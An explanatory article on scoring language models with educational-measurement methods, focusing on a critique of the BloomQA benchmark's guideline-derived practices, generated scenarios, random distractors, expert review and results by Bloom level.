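# Testing language models as students: exam methods, scores for each practice, and Bloom levels

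## What it means to give a language model an exam

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly. Since about 2023, some have borrowed a fuller scoring method from educational measurement, the field behind school exams and admissions tests such as the SAT. They treat the model as a student taking an exam and analyse its answers question by question, with statistics that examiners developed for students.

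Models with nearly the same accuracy can have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The models scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers. OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deductions about three objects, so the total scores would not help someone choose a model for either task.

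Splitting the total by task does not always help. In a task about humorous edits to names, two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right. One variant scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct answer was option A, but about 35 points lower when it was option C. These gaps may reflect how the models pick a letter more than what they know about jokes.

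Accuracy also doesn't show how deeply a model knows the material. A model loses one point whether it fails to recall a rule or fails to use it. A low mark may also result from bad questions. In *Position*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) urge AI evaluators to learn from human testing. They give the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 85.7% on a set of medical exam questions, and ask whether it lost the other 14.3% because of its own limits, momentary lapses or bad questions.

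Some benchmarks contain many leaked or badly written questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using language models as judges. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions on the open web, where they could have entered a model's training data. Every question in HellaSwag broke at least two of 19 rules that educators use for writing questions. Models tended to score higher on the leaked questions and lower on the badly written ones, and discarding the badly written ones changed the ranking of models by more than chance would. The percentages are rough, because the best judge agreed with human annotators on 71% of the checks for leaks and about four in five of the checks for writing errors. Its errors on leaks were mostly missed ones, so the true share of leaked questions is probably higher.

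### Three substitutions

*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the exam approach, in a framework called BloomQA. The framework treats models as students, recommended practices as knowledge points, and the levels of Bloom's taxonomy as cognitive depth. Each substitution lets researchers compute something that plain accuracy does not provide.

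When language models are treated as students, several of them take the same test, and their results form a table called the response matrix. It has one row per model and one column per question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is that model's accuracy, and the average of a column shows how hard that question was for the panel, the set of models that took the test. Comparing a column with the rest of the table also shows whether stronger models tend to get that question right and weaker ones wrong. These column statistics require more than one model. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that a conventional benchmark can evaluate a single model, while psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits, typically needs a large sample of test takers.

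A knowledge point is the smallest unit of subject matter that gets its own score, such as long division within arithmetic. In fields like dietetics or nursing care, much of the knowledge is about what to do, so Chen and colleagues use practices as their units. A practice is one concrete behaviour recommended by a professional guideline. One practice in their dietary set is to limit alcohol to two drinks a day for men and one for women. Each question has one practice as its correct answer, so an evaluator can estimate how likely each model is to answer correctly on each practice. The model spread is the gap between the best and worst models on one practice. When the spread is wide, the choice of model matters a great deal for that practice, even if the models' overall scores are close.

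Bloom's taxonomy is an ordered list of kinds of thinking that starts with recalling facts. Chen and colleagues write a version of each question for each of four levels, keeping the situation it describes the same. This lets them compare accuracy between levels. The Bloom spread is the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels. Interpreting that gap as a difference in depth assumes that each version actually requires the kind of thinking it is labeled with.

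### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose one question on a science quiz is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. The question, its answer options and its marked correct answer together form an *item*. The option marked as correct, carbon dioxide, is the *key*. The wrong options, say oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen, are *distractors*. Oxygen is a good distractor because pupils confuse the gas a plant takes in with the gas it gives off. Writers of test questions often build distractors from common mistakes, according to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation.

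*Difficulty* is how hard an item is for the group that took it. Classroom statistics measure it as the percentage who answered correctly, so if 18 of the 30 pupils choose carbon dioxide, the item's difficulty is 60%. A higher figure therefore means an easier item. The figure depends on the group as well as the question, and a class two years older might reach 95% on the same item. *Understanding Item Analyses*, a University of Washington guide for instructors, gives the ideal difficulty for telling pupils apart as 74% for items with four options and 70% for items with five, a little above the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score.

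*Discrimination* is how well an item separates stronger examinees from weaker ones. It is usually measured as the correlation between pupils' success on the item and their scores on the rest of the test. If the 18 pupils who chose carbon dioxide also did better on the other questions, the item discriminates well. The University of Washington guide rates values above 0.30 as good and values below 0.10 as poor. A negative value suggests a problem with the item, such as a wrong answer key. If the teacher had mistakenly marked oxygen as correct, the pupils who knew the subject would have lost the point and the confused ones would have gained it.

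*Reliability* is the consistency of scores when the examinees' knowledge has not changed. If the class took a second quiz on photosynthesis the next morning and the pupils' scores ranked them in much the same order, the quiz would be reliable.

The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education defines *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. A high mark on the quiz may be good evidence that a pupil knows the facts of photosynthesis but poor evidence that she could run an experiment on it. Difficulty and discrimination cannot show whether a test is valid, because they compare items only with other items on the same test. A quiz whose items all measured reading speed would look excellent by both. Ye and colleagues observe that benchmarks tend to be reliable because they are long,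 but that validity has not been their makers' main concern.

The last term is a unit. Percentages are awkward to add and subtract: ten points from 50% to 60% is a modest gain, while ten points from 89% to 99% removes almost all the errors. Statisticians therefore convert a probability *p* into a *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the photosynthesis item, 18 pupils were right and 12 were wrong, so the odds of a right answer were 1.5 and the logit was about 0.41. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, which raises a pupil's chance from 50% to 73%. A second logit raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. One logit therefore adds 23 percentage points to a 50% chance but only about 7 to an 88% chance.

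The convenience is clear in the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory. Models in this family predict each answer from the examinee's ability and the item's properties. The Rasch model sets the logit of a correct answer equal to ability minus difficulty, both measured in logits, so a higher difficulty does mean a harder item. Winsteps' *Logit and Probit*, a help page for Rasch software, gives the example of people with an ability of 3.7 facing items with a difficulty of 4.5. The difference is −0.8 logits, which gives them about a 30% chance of success. Luo and colleagues use the same equation with a language model as the examinee.

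Chen and colleagues equate a shift of 0.5 logits with a change of roughly 15–20% in the probability of a correct answer. If they mean percentage points, that is too much, because half a logit changes a probability by at most about 12 points, for example from 50% to 62%.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Benjamin Bloom, associate director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, began the taxonomy to help universities exchange test items that measured the same educational objective, so that each would have less work preparing its annual exams. He enlisted measurement specialists from across the United States, who met about twice a year from 1949 and published the taxonomy in 1956. This account comes from *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) by Krathwohl, who helped write both the original and the 2001 revision. The revision kept six levels, changed their names to verbs and swapped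 the top two.

| Level in 2001 | Name in 1956 | Kind of thinking | Example from a lesson on photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Retrieving knowledge from long-term memory | Name the gas that plants take in |
| Understand | Comprehension | Determining the meaning of what is taught | Explain why a plant dies in a dark cupboard |
| Apply | Application | Carrying out a procedure in a given situation | Use a set method to measure the rate of photosynthesis in pondweed |
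| Analyze | Analysis | Breaking material into parts and finding how they relate | Work out from a table of results whether light or temperature held back growth |
| Evaluate | Evaluation (then sixth) | Judging by criteria and standards | Judge whether a classmate's experiment supports her conclusion |
| Create | Synthesis (then fifth) | Combining elements into a new whole | Design an experiment of one's own |

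The 1956 version presented the levels as a cumulative hierarchy, in which a pupil must master each level before the next. On this view, a pupil who cannot remember what photosynthesis is cannot explain it, and one who cannot explain it cannot apply it. If so, examinees should rarely succeed at a higher level after failing at a lower one on the same material, which can be checked against their answers.

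The 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy still ordered the levels by complexity but allowed them to overlap. For example, explaining something (Understand) can demand more than executing a routine procedure (Apply). Krathwohl still expected the centre points of the six levels to run from simple to complex. However, EBSCO's overview of the taxonomy notes that many critics consider it philosophically and empirically unsound. This dispute matters to anyone who uses the levels to measure depth, because without some order among them, a difference in accuracy between Remember and Analyze shows only that one kind of question was harder than the other.

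The revision also added a second dimension, the kind of knowledge involved, which can be factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive (knowledge about one's own thinking). A professional practice is mostly procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. A dietitian can remember a procedure, explain it, apply it or weigh it against alternatives, so each practice can be tested at several Bloom levels.

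### From human exams to BloomQA

Ye and colleagues trace the idea of giving computers human tests to a program that Evans wrote in 1964 to solve parts of intelligence tests. For language models, the turning point was 2023, when OpenAI reported how its GPT models, including the new GPT-4, had done on exams written for people, among them the SAT and the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. Also in 2023, Zhang, Yu and colleagues objected in *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* that such work condensed varied exams into one overall score. They instead used exercises from online courses to diagnose three OpenAI models by Bloom level.

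Zhuang and colleagues went further and called for the statistical tools of testing, in a paper that first appeared in 2023 and reached a major machine-learning conference in 2025. They proposed estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from models' answers, then choosing for each model the items that reveal most about its ability. Researchers still dispute whether tests designed for people mean the same thing when a model takes them.

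By 2026, item statistics were appearing in different kinds of benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computes difficulty and discrimination across models for existing benchmarks. With a pool of 122 models and 1,000 items from one of these benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, the estimates stayed fairly stable when the mix of models changed. *EduArt* (2026), an art-history benchmark of 871 items, reports difficulty and discrimination by question type, and its true/false items separated models least. BloomQA ties scores to particular pieces of professional knowledge and to kinds of thinking, which statistics about the questions do not do by themselves.

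Chen and colleagues released BloomQA in January 2026, partly because earlier benchmarks drew on existing exams and many practical professions have no large bank of exam questions. They generated questions for teaching, dietetics and caregiving from published guidance in each field. Each domain has about 20,000 items, based on about 5,000 scenarios, each written at four Bloom levels, though the paper's introduction gives slightly lower counts for teaching (19,824) and dietetics (18,756). The test uses a sample of 2,400 items per domain, covering 600 scenarios at all four levels. The main panel has eight models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Kimi-K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-80B. These models date from 2023 to 2025 and are now old, so their scores are useful for showing how the method works but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

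## Turning a professional guideline into practices and questions

Chen and colleagues built each of BloomQA's three question sets from one published document. They used the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2020–2025* for dietetics, Lang's book *Small Teaching* for teaching, and *HOPE: The Stroke Recovery Guide* for caregiving. Language models did most of the conversion from text to questions, and specialists in each field checked some of the results.

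Medical researchers had made tests from guidelines before. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) lists several, from a set of ten true-or-false questions about surgical cases to a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 55 decision trees for cancer care. Guidelines are convenient for making tests because experts have already agreed on what a competent professional should do. Lang's book is one author's advice, so the answers in the teaching set have less authority than those in the dietary set.

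### From paragraphs to practices

The procedure first splits the document into paragraphs. A language model classifies each paragraph by whether it recommends something a person could do, and the program discards those that don't. For each remaining paragraph, the model fills in five fields: the goal, context, action, timing and person. Chen and colleagues adapted these fields from the who, what, when, where and why of journalism. Their sample entries for diet would combine into something like "an adult with diabetes (person) chooses whole grains (action) every day (timing) when shopping for groceries (context) to reduce the risk of heart disease (goal)."

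Many paragraphs contain several recommendations, so the next step is to split them into single practices. If one practice combined two behaviours, a low score would not show which one a model had failed to learn. Some practices still contain more than one recommendation. The one on alcohol, for example, sets different limits for men and women, so the scenario in any question about it must make the drinker's sex clear.

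The language model then gives each practice two scores from 1 to 5, one for clarity and one for similarity to the other practices. A practice stays in the set only if

clarity ≥ 4 and similarity ≤ 2

Chen and colleagues explain these limits as counts of fields. At least four of a practice's five fields must have content, and no two practices may share more than two fields. Taken literally, the overlap rule is crude. Advice to eat less salt and advice to eat less saturated fat could both be for healthy adults, every day, to protect the heart. They would share three fields, so the rule would exclude one of them. But two practices that recommend the same action to the same people could both stay if their goals, contexts and timings differed.

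Specialists who had published in education, dietetics, mobility and human factors confirmed that the practices were mutually exclusive and "independently violable", meaning that someone could break one without breaking another. The team then dropped some practices in each field.

| Field | Practices after extraction | Practices kept | Why the others fell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 42 | 36 | No scenario for these six ever passed the automatic checks |
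| Diet | 60 | 55 | Five were specific to children |
| Caregiving | 62 | 52 | Ten concerned patients' care of themselves, with a focus on disability and mental state, and seemed too risky for generated scenarios |

These losses change what the scores mean. The exam omits the ten caregiving practices because they were sensitive, but a family caring for a stroke patient might most want to know whether a model handles those well. The six teaching practices may be missing because they were hard to illustrate without naming them. If so, the exam favours advice that is easy to turn into a story.

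A guideline can also go out of date. In January 2026, the month BloomQA came out, DiNapoli and Rumney of Reuters reported that the new American dietary guidelines had replaced the daily limits on alcohol with general advice to drink less. A model could still pick the old limits as the practice that best fits a scenario about heavy drinking, but that answer would no longer show that it knows the current advice.

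### Showing a practice being broken

BloomQA describes a person who breaks a practice and asks the model to recognise which practice was broken. A direct question, such as "How many drinks a day may a man have?", would test recall of a sentence. GPT-4o-mini wrote the scenarios, roughly 90 to 140 for each practice.

The instructions for the dietary scenarios called for concrete foods and quantities, a mixture of good and less good choices, and time words such as "often". They also required neutral language, so that a client "chooses" a food and never "fails" to choose a better one. For the teaching scenarios, the model received a profile of an invented instructor, with a class size, years of experience and scores on five personality traits, and had to show the personality through behaviour without naming it. In the body of the paper, Chen and colleagues give the scenario length as 80 to 120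 words, but the instructions they print specify 50 to 100.

The stated reason for focusing on violations is research on feedback, which found that people learn most when someone points out and corrects their errors. That argument is about teaching. For a test, a better reason may be that a scenario about good practice would follow many recommendations at once, so several options would be right. The drawback is that every scenario contains a mistake. None describes a dietitian's client who is doing fine, so the test can't detect a model that finds fault with everyone.

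An automatic filter rejected scenarios that gave the answer away. It looked for several kinds of words:

- announcements of a violation, such as "failed to" and "ignored the guideline"
- signs of struggle, such as "unable to" and "difficulty with"
- terms taken straight from the practices
- thoughts that an observer could not see, such as "realizes that" and "feels guilty about"
- absolute words, such as "always" and "impossible", which the team considered unrealistic

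A list of banned phrases catches only the wordings on it. One scenario that passed describes Paul, who makes a quinoa salad and then a pasta dish with a creamy sauce. It mentions "his efforts to limit saturated fat" and later adds that he did not consider how the cheese would raise his saturated fat intake. If the scenario was based on the practice of limiting saturated fat, it nearly states the answer.

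In another scenario that passed, Carol eats potato chips and pepperoni pizza at a friend's house, and on a different evening she chooses a chocolate bar over fruit salad. A dietitian could object to the salt, the saturated fat, the added sugar or the missing fruit, so whether the question has one right answer depends on which other practices are among the options.

### Choosing the wrong options

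BloomQA uses the violated practice as the correct answer and randomly picks distractors from other practices in the same field, three for a diet question and four for a teaching or caregiving question. A language model then rewords all the options for each Bloom level.

This method takes little work. It also has the advantage that every distractor is sound professional advice, so a model can't eliminate one just because it sounds foolish. To answer, the model has to connect the options with the scenario.

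But the distractors were drawn at random, not chosen to suit the scenario, so they are not guaranteed to meet the standards for good exam questions. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends following educators' rules: a distractor must be truly wrong, offer no shortcut to the answer and not be too easy to rule out. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025), a checklist for people who write medical exam questions, similarly calls for one correct answer and plausible distractors.

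The risk of a second defensible answer is easy to estimate. Suppose that three other dietary practices would also fit the scenario about Carol. A diet question draws three distractors from the 54 practices that are not the key. The chance that all three draws miss the awkward practices is

(51/54) × (50/53) × (49/52) ≈ 0.84

So about 16% of questions with such a scenario would have at least two defensible answers. In caregiving, where the program draws four distractors from 51 practices, the figure would be 22% if three of those practices also fit the scenario. In teaching, where it draws four from 35, three such practices would raise the figure to 31%. Nobody knows how many practices fit a typical scenario, so these figures only show that a small overlap can give many questions more than one defensible answer.

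The opposite fault is more likely when the practices cover very different topics. If a scenario is about a man's drinking and the distractors concern whole grains, prenatal vitamins and infant formula, a model can answer correctly without knowing the guideline by picking the only option that mentions alcohol.

Asking a language model to write better distractors can produce ones that are implausible or also correct. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, used a language model to add answer options. Balepur and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change", which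 means the same thing.

A dietitian could write a better distractor, for example by using the fact that clients often count a large glass of wine as one drink. But this takes expert time for every question, which BloomQA was designed to save.

### What the expert review covered

Chen and colleagues drew 50 scenarios at random from each field and had three experts independently judge whether each one broke exactly one practice, avoided hints, and was realistic. They reported 94% agreement between the reviewers (141 of 150) and an acceptance rate of 96%. Most of the rejected scenarios subtly gave away the answer, for example with the phrase "aren't sufficient".

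The reviewers' 94% agreement is only modestly better than chance, because they accepted nearly every scenario. Three people who each accepted 96% of scenarios at random would all give the same verdict on about 88% of them. It is also unclear what the 94% measures. According to an appendix, three experts compared 150 pairs of scenarios, one in each pair by GPT-4o-mini and the other by Claude Sonnet 4, and found the two indistinguishable in 94% of cases, again 141 of 150. If both passages describe the same result, it shows that the two models write about equally well but doesn't measure whether the reviewers agreed on the quality of a scenario.

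The acceptance rate is more informative. With 150 scenarios, a rate of 96% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 92% to 98%. If the true rate is 96%, about 200 of the 5,000 scenarios in each field would be faulty. That is tolerable for a benchmark that averages over many questions, as long as the faults are scattered, but if they cluster in a few practices, the scores for those practices will be wrong.

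A sample of 50 is too small to find such clusters. It contains about one scenario per practice, so a fault that ruined every scenario for one practice would probably show up only once and look like an isolated error.

The review also covered only the scenario. The experts did not see the key alongside the randomly drawn distractors in the finished questions, so they could not have noticed a second defensible answer. They also did not review the options that a language model had rewritten for the four Bloom levels. An automatic step discarded rewritten questions if the marked answer had changed or if the distractors were irrelevant or unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues do not explain how a program recognised an irrelevant distractor.

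Rewriting could easily introduce errors. Balepur and colleagues gave three recent models a list of writing errors to correct in questions from TruthfulQA. The models introduced at least one new error in 56% to 68% of the questions. BloomQA's rewriting task is different and perhaps easier, but it changes every option in every question.

### Item SM_06

Chen and colleagues print the full text of one teaching question that passed all these checks. It is based on practice SM_06, which is to make the most of students' predictions. An instructor who asks a class for predictions at the start of a session should return to them before the end and discuss both their accuracy and the reasoning behind them. If she asks at the end, she should return to them at the start of the next session.

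In the scenario, Dr. Lisa opens an introductory political science class by asking her 155 students to predict the outcome of current events. She can't keep track of so many. By the time she returns to the predictions, many students have lost interest and some have forgotten what they said. The question for the Remember level is which practice the scenario violates.

| Option | Practice | Fit with the scenario |
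|---|---|---|
| A (key) | "Maximize the learning benefits of predictions" | The only option that mentions predictions |
| B | Extend an activity beyond class time | Weak |
| C | Improve learning without adding to the grading workload | Arguable, since the workload is what defeats her |
| D | Identify misconceptions and adapt the teaching | Weak |
| E | Distribute attention fairly among students | Arguable in a class of 155 |

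The scenario contains the words "predict", "prediction" and "predictions". At all four Bloom levels, the key (option A) is the only option that uses any of them. A program could therefore choose A every time by matching unusual words in the scenario and the options, without any knowledge of teaching.

Writers of exams for people know this flaw well. NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from the American body that certifies physician assistants, warns that a word appearing in the question and in only one option gives away the correct answer. It suggests adding the word to a second option.

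This repair is hard to make in BloomQA. A scenario about a teacher who mishandles predictions has to mention predictions, and distractors drawn at random will usually be about something else, so the fault probably affects many practices with a distinctive subject. A distractor about predictions would remove the clue. Chen and colleagues quote one such practice from their teaching set, which is to begin each class by revisiting students' earlier predictions. But Dr. Lisa might well be breaking that one too, which would give the question two right answers. The best distractor would be a practice about predictions that she clearly follows, such as asking for them at the start of class, but someone would have to choose it by hand.

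The filter should have caught some of this, because it was supposed to reject terms taken from the practices. The published examples of banned words also include "address", and the scenario contains "addresses". Either the filter matched only exact words or the teaching set had a different list.

It is hard to tell how much the clue helped. SM_06 appeared in 17 scenarios, and so in 68 questions, which nine models answered with an average accuracy of 72.7%. The eight models of the main panel averaged about 60% on teaching as a whole. The word may have revealed the answer, or SM_06 may simply be an easy practice. The model spread was 0.912, so the worst model had an estimated chance of success below 9%, even with the clue, when guessing would give 20%. Chen and colleagues call the practice highly discriminating, which is true by their measure, but a question that careful readers could solve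 by matching words would also separate them from poor readers.

To help show how much word matching could explain the models' scores, an evaluator could write a short program that always picks the option sharing the most distinctive words with the scenario, and report its accuracy as a baseline alongside the models' accuracy. Word matching would be a minor concern if the program scored 25% on the teaching set, but a score of 60% would equal the panel's average. Chen and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

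### Practices that models answered worse than chance

The scores did expose another fault in the writing. On five dietary practices, the models' estimated accuracy was below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. A model that knew nothing would score about 25%, so a lower figure means that something drew the models toward a wrong option. They may share a misconception, or the question may be bad. Deciding between these requires someone to read the questions. (Answer patterns can also reveal wrong keys, a method covered with the scoring of single questions.)

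Human reviewers judged the advice in the five practices valid. Chen and colleagues name three of them: taking a daily prenatal vitamin and mineral supplement, seeking a health professional's advice on calorie intake during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and staying below set amounts of folic acid and iron while breastfeeding. This is ordinary guidance, and the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) tells health professionals much the same about prenatal supplements.

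The scenarios were the problem, because many of them were about men. The program that invented the clients picked each one's sex, age and health condition, and the instructions combined this profile with the practice. Each practice had a field for the person it applied to, but evidently nothing forced the profile to match it, so GPT-4o-mini had to write about a man who neglects his prenatal vitamins. It often wrote a story about a man who "had a family", and the models understandably chose some other practice.

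The leakage rules may have made this worse. A man can sensibly appear in such a scenario if he is shopping or cooking for a pregnant partner. But the banned phrases include "takes care of", "cares for her", "shops for her" and "makes sure her", so the filter would have rejected a scenario that explained his role in those words and accepted one that left it unclear.

Scores on one caregiving practice also fell below chance. The practice advises caregivers to ask a doctor whether it is safe to leave the patient alone. It also concerns the caregiver's own health, but every scenario dealt only with the patient's.

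Removing the flagged practices changed the models' estimated accuracies by at most 6.2 percentage points in diet and 1.9 in caregiving, without changing their ranking. An evaluator who only wants to rank models could therefore ignore the fault, but the scores on those practices are useless for judging whether a model gives good advice on pregnancy.

This kind of check detects only faults that lower scores, so it misses clues that raise them, like the one in SM_06. No teaching practice fell below chance, but that does not show that the teaching questions were better written.

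Low scores are just as ambiguous in other tests built from guidelines. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care, and no model was right on 42% of them. They asked oncologists to check the marked answers behind this result, since errors in the answer key would look the same as a weakness shared by all the models. The oncologists upheld a much larger share of the answers taken from American cancer guidelines than of those taken from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. For the case reports, the marked answer was the treatment the patient's doctor had given, and journals tend to publish unusual cases.

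### Experts with a plan, and questions from old exams

Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) based the test of teaching knowledge in *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark* on Russia's professional standard for teachers. Because the model was meant to work as an assistant, they picked out duties that a teacher could hand to one, such as preparing assignments or suggesting ways to organise a lesson. From these they derived 16 content areas, including classroom management and multicultural education, and divided each into smaller units.

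The result was a *blueprint*, a plan that links each question to a duty, a unit of content and a Bloom level. Kardanova and colleagues argue that the plan should follow what the profession needs, regardless of what the model is likely to have read. A test written to make models fail would measure something of little use to teachers.

They then recruited 34 specialists, including professors, school principals and teachers, and trained them to write questions. They asked the writers to base distractors on typical errors from their own experience and to avoid sources popular with general readers. Every question went through three reviews. Supervisors of each content team checked, among other things, that the keyed answer was definitely correct, that no distractor was obviously wrong, and that no option was partly correct. Test development specialists reviewed the questions' form, and the project's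 managers checked the questions against rules written for language models.

BloomQA's experts reviewed 1% of the scenarios and none of the finished questions, while the Russian reviewers saw all of their finished questions. They would probably have rejected a question about a man's prenatal vitamins, and the rule against partly correct options might have led them to query SM_06. But this approach produced fewer questions. The 34 writers produced 3,936 according to the paper's text, or 3,963 according to its tables, compared with about 20,000 in each field for BloomQA.

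GPT-4, the only model tested, answered 39.2% of the questions correctly. It did best on classroom management, at 61.0%, and poorly on project-based learning, at 28.2%. These scores are not comparable with BloomQA's because many of the Russian questions have several correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose exactly the right set. With four options there are 15 possible sets, so a random guess would succeed about 7% of the time. The paper's results by Bloom level are unreliable because the totals for the three levels (43.9%, 48.2% and 41%) are all higher than the overall score, which should be an average of the three.

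Writing questions carefully does not prove that a test works. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that removing a flaw changes a question but is not yet evidence about the scores. Kardanova and colleagues left the statistics on difficulty and discrimination to a later article. BloomQA's questions are less carefully written, but it has much better data on how they perform.

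The usual alternative to both is to collect questions from existing exams. Balepur and colleagues found that these have far fewer writing flaws than questions written by crowdworkers or programs, as one would expect from professional educators. They also found that more of the exam questions were on the open web, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. You, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that exams also have gaps in coverage, because one paper is too short to cover everything in a subject. For *CK12*, their Chinese benchmark of school subjects, they divided the curriculum into 1,989 small knowledge points and aimed for ten questions of each type on every point, though some points have only one or a few types. Their questions came from an education company's private bank, which reduces the risk of leaks, although some had appeared in schools' exam papers.

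For a subject like school mathematics, existing exams are a sensible source of questions if the evaluator has access to a private collection and checks its coverage. Expert writers are worth paying for when the score will support a serious decision, such as whether a school should let a model advise its teachers. Experts also wrote the questions for FinCDM, a finance benchmark.

Generating questions from a guideline makes most sense where no bank of exams exists, or where the advice changes often. The cancer benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrates the second case, because its program can read a new edition of the guidelines and produce a new set of questions in one run. The program also keeps the guidelines' branches, so the right answer may be to ask for a missing test result before choosing a treatment. BloomQA's list of separate practices doesn't allow for such an answer. Generation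 is a poor choice when the evaluator can't get specialists to read a good number of finished questions for every practice.

### Questions to ask of a test plan

In January 2026 the American standards institute NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it, the draft begins with defining the objectives of an evaluation and selecting benchmarks, before anyone runs a test. Ye and colleagues describe a stricter scheme, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, which asks a benchmark's makers to justify their choices about capability, content, adaptation, assembly and evidence. Someone deciding whether to trust a test like BloomQA can start with these questions:

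- What decision will the score support, and which duties of the job does the plan cover?
- Which edition of which document stands behind each key, and who will update the questions when it changes?
- Which practices fell out along the way, and do they matter for the decision?
- Could a person break each practice without breaking another one on the list?
- Who confirmed that each distractor is wrong for its particular scenario?
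- Did specialists read finished questions, with their final wording, for every practice?
- How well does a program do if it only matches words between the scenario and the options?
- When nearly all models miss a question, does a specialist read it before anyone blames the models?

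## Using Bloom levels to measure depth

A dietitian may know the recommended limits on alcohol but fail to notice that a client exceeds them, or notice but not know what to suggest instead. BloomQA is designed to distinguish these cases with four versions of each question, one each for the levels Remember, Understand, Apply and Analyze. If the versions differ only in the kind of thinking they require, a model that does well at Remember and badly at Analyze has shallow knowledge of the practice. This is hard to achieve because a question that requires different thinking also needs different words.

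### Four versions of each question

Chen and colleagues keep the scenario, the practices offered and the key the same in all four versions. They change the question, and a language model rewords the options, following a different rule for each level. The last column of the table shows the key for item SM_06, about Dr. Lisa, who can't keep track of her 155 students' predictions.

| Level | Question | Rule for the options | Key of SM_06, shortened |
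|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice does the scenario violate? | Leave the practice as it is | Maximize the benefits of predictions |
| Understand | Which practice explains why the problem occurred? | Give a cause and an effect | Without this, students may not engage fully |
| Apply | Which practice should she use next time? | Describe a future action | Address predictions in class discussions |
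| Analyze | Which practice fits best compared to the others? | Give a pro and a con | Engages students in their own thinking, but may fail if they are unprepared or the timing is poor |

The language model used the description of the practice to reword each option, without tailoring it to the scenario. The rewording can therefore make a distractor fit the scenario by accident. In the Understand version, one distractor mentions the risk of disengagement and another the risk of poor retention, and Dr. Lisa's students did lose interest and forget their predictions. The Remember versions of these distractors mention neither problem.

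The fixed key causes a different problem at the Apply level. In the keyed answer, Dr. Lisa addresses the predictions in class, but there are too many for her to do so. One distractor is to use digital discussion boards, which might help with 155 students. The practice someone failed to follow is not always the best remedy, so a key that is right for the Remember question can be debatable for the Apply question.

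Chen and colleagues leave out the top two levels, Evaluate and Create, arguing that multiple-choice questions can't validly test open-ended reasoning or original work. They are clearly right about Create, since picking a ready-made answer doesn't involve creating anything. The case for leaving out Evaluate is less clear. The literature review in *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing* (2025), a study of an Iranian entrance exam, cites researchers on both sides. BloomQA's own Analyze question requires choosing the best fit among options that list pros and cons, which is close to judging by criteria, the taxonomy's definition of Evaluate. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, covers all six levels.

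### Scores by level

Accuracy does not fall steadily from Remember to Analyze in any of BloomQA's three fields, so the levels do not run from easy to hard. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models in the main panel.

| Level | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 62.0% (−0.73) | 67.0% (+0.39) | 67.4% (−0.97) |
| Understand | 56.0% (−1.06) | 56.3% (−0.06) | 73.1% (−0.60) |
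| Apply | 48.5% (−1.39) | 62.0% (+0.24) | 71.6% (−0.70) |
| Analyze | 74.1% (0) | 58.5% (0) | 81.0% (0) |

The figures in brackets are coefficients from a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between language models and between practices. Each coefficient is the difference between a level and Analyze in log-odds (logits). In teaching, the coefficient of −1.39 for Apply means that the odds of a correct answer were a quarter of the odds at Analyze. All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for Understand in diet.

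Analyze was the easiest Bloom level in teaching and caregiving, and Remember was the easiest in diet. The gap between the easiest and hardest levels was about 26 percentage points in teaching, 14 in caregiving and 11 in diet.

The regression assumes each Bloom level has the same effect on every model, which hides some exceptions. In teaching, Llama 3.3 70B did better at Remember (51.2%) than at Analyze (42.7%), and Mixtral 8×7B scored about 20% at every level, which is the rate for guessing. In caregiving, all eight models did best at Analyze.

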